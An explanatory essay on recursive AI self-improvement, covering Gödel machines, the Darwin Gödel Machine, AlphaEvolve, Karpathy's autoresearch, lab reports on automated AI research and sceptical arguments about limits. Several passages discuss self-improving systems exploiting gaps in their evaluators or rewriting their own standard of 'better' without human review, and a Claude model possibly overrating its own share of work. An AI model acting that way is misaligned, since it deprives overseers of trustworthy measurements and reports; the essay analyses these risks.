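*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, called the proof searcher, looks for better code.

The program also contains axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The search then works as follows:

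1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove from the axioms that running the candidate now gives a higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone has a high value if the searcher would soon find something better. Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left, scores one point per problem and needs 100 steps for each. It solves no problems while it searches. A rewrite that takes 10,000 steps to install would reduce the steps per problem to 80 and raise the total from 10,000 points to 12,375. But suppose another 200,000 steps of search would find a rewrite that reduces the steps per problem to 50 and also takes 10,000 steps to install. Waiting for it gives 15,800 points. Installing both rewrites gives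 only 15,600, so the machine should skip the first. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best available, given its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

The proof requirement also explains why the machine has remained theoretical. A proof has to account for whatever the unmodified program might find later, and it needs axioms that describe what will happen after the change. Schmidhuber gives such an axiom for how a processor's instruction pointer advances, but nobody can write them for a language model with billions of weights or for a user's next request. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help or confuse the model depending on its training and the task. An experiment can measure the effect, but nobody can prove it from known axioms.

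Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some real improvements that it could not prove. A realistic machine would also miss every improvement whose proof takes too long to find.

People still choose the standard of success, because they write the utility function into the machine's axioms. The machine could delete that function from its code, but only after proving that the deletion would yield higher utility, as measured by the same function.

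*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible approximations to the arrival of capable language-model agents. The systems that followed tested each change instead of requiring a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, whose weights stay frozen, and Python code that gives the model its instructions and two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views and edits files. The DGM then repeats these steps 80 times:

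1. A program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent therefore doesn't need to beat its parent to stay in the archive. A low score only makes it less likely to have offspring. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, did worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

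The main run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of them and the best one solved 50.0%, both with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and more than doubled on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% probably comes from picking the best of many agents on a small test.

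Programmers who build coding agents would recognize most of the new features. The improved agents could view selected lines instead of a whole file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

These features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

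It's harder to tell whether the agents became better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that a coding benchmark measures this ability, because editing an agent is a coding task. They also ran a version in which the first agent wrote every modification. Its gains came early and then tapered off, which suggests that the later agents in the full system were better editors. A more direct test would be to give an early agent and a late one the same code to improve and compare the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) argues more generally that evidence about what a self-improving system produces can't replace evidence about the process of improvement.

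Of the six components, the DGM changed only the performance element. The agents altered which text reached the model and what happened to its output, but they did not train the model. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts but leave this to future work because of the computation it needs. Even without training the model, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents also could not edit the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

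Later systems changed parts of that procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses the possibility that an agent that codes well will produce poor descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, can edit the code that creates new agents. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, it could not edit the code that scores those agents.

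The post also gives a cheaper example of this work. In about 17 hours and for about $50 of computing, an agent improved the code around the model Kimi K3. The model then solved 79 of the 89 tasks on the benchmark Terminal Bench, up from 69. Scores on visible tasks can overstate such gains. On HarnessOpt-Bench, which scores the edited agents on hidden tasks, results varied sharply with the model and the task over 111 runs.

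### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in a 2025 technical report, also improves programs by editing and testing them. It can work on almost any problem whose solutions a computer can score. A user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to some of the better programs so far, and the evaluator runs and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its database, which it can divide into separate populations to preserve variety.

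One of the system's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists data-centre scheduling and hardware circuit design among the system's uses.

In the result most directly relevant to self-improvement, AlphaEvolve sped up a *kernel* by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computationally heavy operation on a chip, and this one is used to train Google's Gemini models. Gemini models also generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so they helped improve the software that trains their successors.

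Novikov and colleagues report that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that is 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel originally took up about 5% of the run. Saving 19% of that 5% shortens the run by about 1%.

A faster kernel does the same job as the old one, so the data, the loss, the architecture and the optimizer can stay the same. It changes the computing budget, which is not one of the six components. Google can use the saved 1% to finish sooner or to train on slightly more text. Neither improves AlphaEvolve's programming until someone trains a new model and connects it to the system.

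People also do much of the work before a search begins. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject-matter experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A kernel is an unusually convenient target because its correct output is known and its running time can be measured.

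### Autoresearch

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, comes closer to redesigning training. It lets a coding agent experiment with the training of a small language model on one GPU. The repository has three main files, which the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes:

- *program.md* contains a person's instructions to the agent.
- *prepare.py* downloads the data and trains the tokenizer. The agent may not change it.
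- *train.py* contains the code that the agent edits.

The agent changes *train.py* and trains the model for exactly five minutes. If the validation loss, measured in bits per byte, falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent may not install new packages or alter the evaluation code (techntrek, 2026).

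In an early run, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, according to Garry's List. Some changes will look good by luck, since two training runs with different seeds rarely have exactly the same loss. If no change made a real difference, the nth experiment would still beat the baseline and every earlier experiment with probability 1/(n + 1). Over 83 experiments, the expected number of such lucky records is

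1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84,

or about 4. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain all 15, though it could explain a few of them.

A longer run offers better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, about 3% of the changes it tried. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which was still small by commercial standards. The time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Changes that had helped the small model only by chance would probably not have helped the larger one. The company Prime Intellect later ran the same kind of loop for 10,000 trials and beat a baseline set by people, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

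The agent can change the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size in the same experiment. That covers much of both the hypothesis space and the learning algorithm, and nobody has to list the options in advance. The agents that wrote new linear-attention designs were similar, but they worked with fixed optimizer settings.

The five-minute limit, a stopping rule that Karpathy chose, also affects which architectures and settings the agent finds. A larger network takes longer for each update, so it completes fewer updates in five minutes and can perform worse than a small network that it would beat after a day of training. Similarly, the best script on a fast GPU may not be the best on a slow one.

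### What each system changed

The table lists what each system could change and what each change had to achieve. The AlphaEvolve row covers only its work on Gemini's kernel.

| System | What changed | What stayed the same | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Potentially any component | Hardware, and the utility function unless a proof favours changing it | Proof of higher expected utility |
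| Darwin Gödel Machine | Performance element | The other five components and the model's weights | Coding tasks with tests |
| AlphaEvolve | None of the six; training became faster | All six | Correct output and running time |
| Autoresearch | Hypothesis space and learning algorithm, apart from the time limit | Training data, tokenizer, next-token labels and performance element | Validation loss after five minutes |

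People supplied the evaluator in every row of the table. None of the three working systems could raise its score by editing the test, though each could still exploit any gap in it.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system in each one improves. The largest group, with 393 papers (31%), covers behaviour in use, such as revising an answer or editing an agent's tools. Another 340 (27%) cover training on data or rewards that the system generates. In 318 papers (25%) the system improves the evaluator, and in 139 (11%) it improves the research process. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

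The figure for evaluators probably overestimates how often researchers work on them. Chen and colleagues added 379 of the papers through extra searches on three topics that their first search had covered thinly, including evaluation. They sorted the papers mainly by keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections.

Many papers about evaluators describe how to design a better judge or a stricter test, which people then use to train something else, rather than a system that rewrites its own evaluator. Chen and colleagues classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their sample as "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. They found very few in which a system changes its own definition of "better" and applies the result without human review. Their sample doesn't cover work that companies haven't published.

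### Changing itself or building a successor

"Self-improvement" can describe two arrangements. In one, the changed system makes the next change. The DGM works this way because each new agent can become a parent. So does SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training text, because the training updates that same model.

In the other arrangement, a model helps to build a different model. The weights of the Gemini models that worked on the kernel did not change, and only later models benefited from the faster training. The two models are less closely related in autoresearch, where the agent that edits the script is usually a large commercial model and the model it trains is small. The small model never takes over the editing, so an 11% improvement in it does not make the agent better at the next experiment.

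An edit to an agent's code takes effect the next time the code runs. A successor model needs a full training run, which can take weeks, and someone has to decide to start the run and then to deploy the model. People can test the successor before deploying it, but the test is less useful if they rely on the old model to do it.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now often means that an AI system develops its own successor, so the "self" that improves is a line of models rather than a single model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase this way and says that the company has not reached this point.

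### What the laboratories report

Two companies published measurements of this second arrangement in September 2026. Anthropic's index measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. It uses a scale of automation levels from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

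Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. The share Claude led may also have risen faster than its ability. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to AL4.

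The index depends heavily on how Anthropic defined and rated the tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. That second model may share any tendency Claude has to overrate its own part in joint work. Anthropic calls the index a prototype.

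In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases the claim on its own measurements. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday defined as eight hours. The figure counts running time, so ten agents that each spend eight hours on an idea that fails add ten workdays to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the number as a measure of how much work researchers hand to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

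Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI found that its agents' rates rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was unclear. If those sessions failed more often than the others, the real success rates are lower than the published ones.

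OpenAI also classified the agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a very small share. A plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, so the share of text may understate how much planning the agents do. OpenAI says, however, that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

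Anthropic's index and OpenAI's workdays can't be compared, because the index rates how independently AI works and the workdays count hours. Epoch AI describes its list of more than sixty tasks as a first attempt and has asked readers to report missing tasks. Outsiders also can't check the underlying records. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

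Access to a model lets outside reviewers gather their own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which drew on a survey of staff. METR recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different wording and more detailed answer options. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company and give them access to data and systems comparable to that of its employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

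## Do human-fixed components limit self-improvement?

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, but people still choose the research goals and decide which results to use. Sceptics have long argued that this dependence on people is permanent, because a learning system always works within a framework it did not choose.

### The argument from fixed components

The argument has four steps:

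1. A learner selects one hypothesis from a space that people gave it.
2. It can't change that space or any of the other five components.
3. How well a system learns depends on the six components.
4. A learning system therefore can't improve its own ability to learn unless people change the components for it.

The Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology article gives an early version of the argument that human-fixed components limit self-improvement. It states that a single-layer learning system "can never move outside its world model" to take a radically different view of its task.

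Selecting from a given hypothesis space restricts a learner less than it seems to, because a hypothesis can itself be a procedure for learning. For example, the transformer that training selects can still learn from the examples in a prompt while its weights are frozen, which is called in-context learning.

The claim that the learner can't change its components is nearly true during a single training run, although some learners choose part of their own data. The third step is also sound.

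However, it doesn't follow that human-fixed components limit self-improvement. Suppose a company trains a model with the optimizer AdamW, and the model then writes the training script for its successor, replacing AdamW with an optimizer it designed. The optimizer stays constant during each run, but no person chose the new one. In the argument, "learning system" refers to both the program that runs during training and the model it produces. Although the program can't rewrite its own settings, the model can change them for the next run by writing new code. Agents in autoresearch already rewrite training code this way, though only for small models.

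The Encyclopedia article leaves room for this, because its claim covers only a single layer.

### The bootstrap fallacy

A broader objection is that no machine can improve itself without limit. By the 2000s, some researchers called the belief in such a machine the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sets out three arguments for their view:

- **Experience.** Decades of attempts had failed. The best-known were AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that generated new concepts. Both seemed to work well at first and then ran out of steam.
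- **Animals.** Chimpanzees learn, but only up to a clear ceiling, and even people don't experience runaway improvement.
- **Inductive bias.** A learner needs a strong bias to learn quickly, but a strong bias narrows what it can learn.

The argument from bias depends on the bias staying the same, but an outer learner can replace it between runs, as Samuel's checkers program did when it swapped board features.

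Hall's main counterexamples are evolution and science. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so if such processes always stalled, life should not have progressed past single cells. Hall finds science the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but science as a whole keeps learning and sometimes replaces its own basic concepts. He concludes that the case for calling unlimited self-improvement a fallacy relies mostly on generalizing from brains and programs that were below the necessary level of ability.

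Scientists are limited learners, but together they form a system that can keep improving with no obvious limit. They constantly get outside evidence from experiments, however, so their success is little evidence that a program shut off from the world could do the same.

The argument from experience is weaker than it was in 2007, when Hall noted that research on programs that write programs had largely disappeared. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. That removes one obstacle that stopped the early programs, but it doesn't show that improvement can continue indefinitely.

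### Does every layer need another layer?

A sceptic can reply that a model rewriting training code is just a new top layer with its own fixed assumptions. The agent in autoresearch, for example, has frozen weights, written instructions, a five-minute limit and a validation score. If another program sets these, that program also has a framework and an evaluator, so the top layer always has something fixed in advance, however many layers there are.

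A component that humans fix limits self-improvement only if it excludes something better. The search over 15-layer image networks could never have found attention, because its fixed list of options excluded it. An agent that writes Python can express any learning algorithm that a computer can run, so its practical limits are its ideas, its computing power and the quality of its tests. Fixed rules can also leave a lot of room for improvement. The rules of chess have hardly changed in a century, but the best players and programs have become much stronger.

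Each model in a series can also write some of the training code for the next, instead of the layers forming a tower. The next model is then trained with settings that were set by its predecessor. Some settings are fixed during every run, but any of them can change in a later run.

People are in a similar position, since nobody chose how their brain forms memories. Hall points out that we can't visualize four-dimensional objects, yet we have found other ways to represent them and predict their properties.

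The evaluator is a harder case. If an agent makes the optimizer worse, the validation loss rises and the agent discards the change, but if it makes the validation test itself worse, the test may not reveal the mistake. A system with a bad evaluator can also keep improving by the wrong measure rather than stop at some level of performance. For example, a more accurate predictor of medical costs would still have underestimated Black patients' needs.

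A self-improving system does need some standard that it can't simply rewrite in its own favour, and this is the only part of the sceptical argument that holds. Machines can apply that standard without a person, as when a clock times a program or a proof checker rejects a proof. But someone or something still has to decide that speed or proof matters.

### Are data and hardware the real limits?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more specific case against an intelligence explosion, in which a system's intelligence grows faster and faster as it improves itself. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

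rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose intelligence I starts at 1 and optimization power equals I. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and passes 22,000 after ten units of time. If recalcitrance also equals I, perhaps because the system makes the easy discoveries first, intelligence grows by 1 per unit and reaches only 11 in the same time.

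To judge which case is more realistic, Benthall considers how an agent could get better at prediction:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than an exact one.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Benthall argues that an agent can't do this intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever it has not learned.
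- It could get better data, but these have to come from outside.

He concludes that such a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that how hard these are to get depends on its environment. He acknowledges that the argument isn't decisive.

The limits on accuracy and speed exist, but the argument doesn't show how close current systems are to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Much of that progress came before AI agents could do useful research. The reduction shows that software alone had a lot of room for improvement.

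Benthall's point about the prior holds for one learner with one set of data. An outer learner can use experience from other tasks to choose a better starting point, as the search behind DiscoRL did. That starting point is fixed for the inner learner, but the outer learner got it from data, so Benthall's limit on the prior becomes his limit on data.

That leaves data and hardware, which a program can't create by editing itself. But an AI system in use can run experiments to collect data, and its owner can spend the revenue it earns on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic feedback loops in their model, although they expect the larger ones to be slower than improvements in algorithms. Benthall's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within an isolated computer, but less reason to doubt one that involves a whole company.

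### Zenil's proof about self-training

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, uses mathematics to argue that a model can't keep improving by training on its own output. In his model, each generation learns from the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is the distribution of real data, Q is the output of the current model, and α is the share of fresh real data. Zenil treats a falling α as the mark of an autonomous system. He argues that as α approaches zero, the models lose variety and drift away from P.

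For example, suppose people answer "yes" to a question half the time, a model has learned this exactly, and α is zero. With an unlimited sample of the model's answers, the next model would also say "yes" half the time. With only 100 answers, 54 might happen to be "yes", so the next model would say "yes" 54% of the time and later models would start from there. The share drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. On average, the chance that two answers differ falls by 1% per generation, so it halves after 69 generations. Fresh real data would move the share back towards 50%, but this effect weakens as α falls.

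The paper originally called this degeneration inevitable. A revised version corrects the proof, because α can fall to zero without causing collapse if the shares of real data add up to an unlimited total. Leaving sampling errors aside, each generation multiplies the model's existing error by 1 − α. Compare two ways for α to approach zero:

| α in successive generations | Share of the original error left |
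|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | 1/(n + 1) after n generations, which approaches zero |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | never less than one half |

Each generation also adds new sampling errors, so the samples would have to grow as well.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that each model only imitates the mixture, with no independent check of the synthetic data's quality. Many self-improving systems don't meet this assumption. For example, Absolute Zero checks its answers with Python, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores its programs. In the revised version, Zenil agrees that such systems are not closed, and also counts proof checkers, experiments and the rules of a game as outside signals. A program can learn a game entirely by playing against itself because the rules decide who won, and the program can't change them.

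A system can therefore be autonomous without being isolated. Without a human supervisor, it could collect more outside evidence than people do now, for example by designing its own experiments.

The proof is more relevant to a model that is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer or that learns from a judge much like itself. In an exploratory test of how language models predict sequences of digits, Zenil found that models from the same family deviated from a theoretical ideal in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families did (0.29). If the same is true of ordinary tasks, a judge from the same family could miss errors it shares with the model it judges.

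### How strong does the feedback loop have to be?

Even if no component sets a ceiling, self-improvement could be slow. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. This happens only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads, through better AI and more productive research, to a further gain of more than 1%.

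They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their estimates, the loop works as follows:

1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, so 0.065 points add about 0.6%.
3. A 0.6% increase in research effort eventually produces a further 0.6% gain in efficiency.

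The original 1% therefore leads to another 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop more than doubles the effect of a discovery, but each round is smaller than the last. The loop would sustain itself only if each point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. The third step assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold. With that figure and the rest unchanged, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so the current 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

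The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both estimates imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but the large difference between them suggests that nobody can yet measure its strength well.

The 9% figure comes from uncertain reports of how much AI helps engineers. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the real gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers in which estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

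### The case for friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose coding takes up 80% of a research project, and human judgment and waiting for experiments take up 20%. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 28% of its former time. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes 20% of its former time, so it can't go more than five times as fast.

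Lambert adds that copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas, so each extra agent contributes less. Many researchers can direct three or four agents, but few could find useful tasks for 300 every day. He also doubts that success on one measure, such as the validation loss in autoresearch, will carry over to building a leading model, which requires researchers to balance many goals. Companies will still have to decide which projects get expensive computing time.

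Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for similar bottlenecks. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed. Progress might therefore come in spurts, as AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and is then held back by the others. AI could also get much better at research without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy, because self-improvement needs only the skills that improve AI.

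These frictions limit the speed of progress only while they last. The factor of five in the example assumes that AI never takes over any of the remaining 20%. OpenAI's data show that its agents still do very little high-level planning, which supports Lambert for now. If the agents learned to plan well, the limit would rise.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another factor, the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. If training, testing and deploying a new model takes a year, even a strong feedback loop will take years to have a large effect. Other improvements, such as a better coding tool, can help within days.

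### Has the acceleration begun?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The best independent evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing people and examining the performance of unreleased models. METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*.

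METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If it is right, AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI has not yet produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

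Amodei and the sceptics can therefore both be partly right. Progress at one leading company has sped up, and AI is probably a major reason. But one speed-up doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. It may instead continue steadily at the new, faster pace.

Testing for self-sustaining acceleration would require knowing whether progress keeps speeding up when staff and computing power stay the same, but both have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR found that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the key stages of training without people. It also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the following year.
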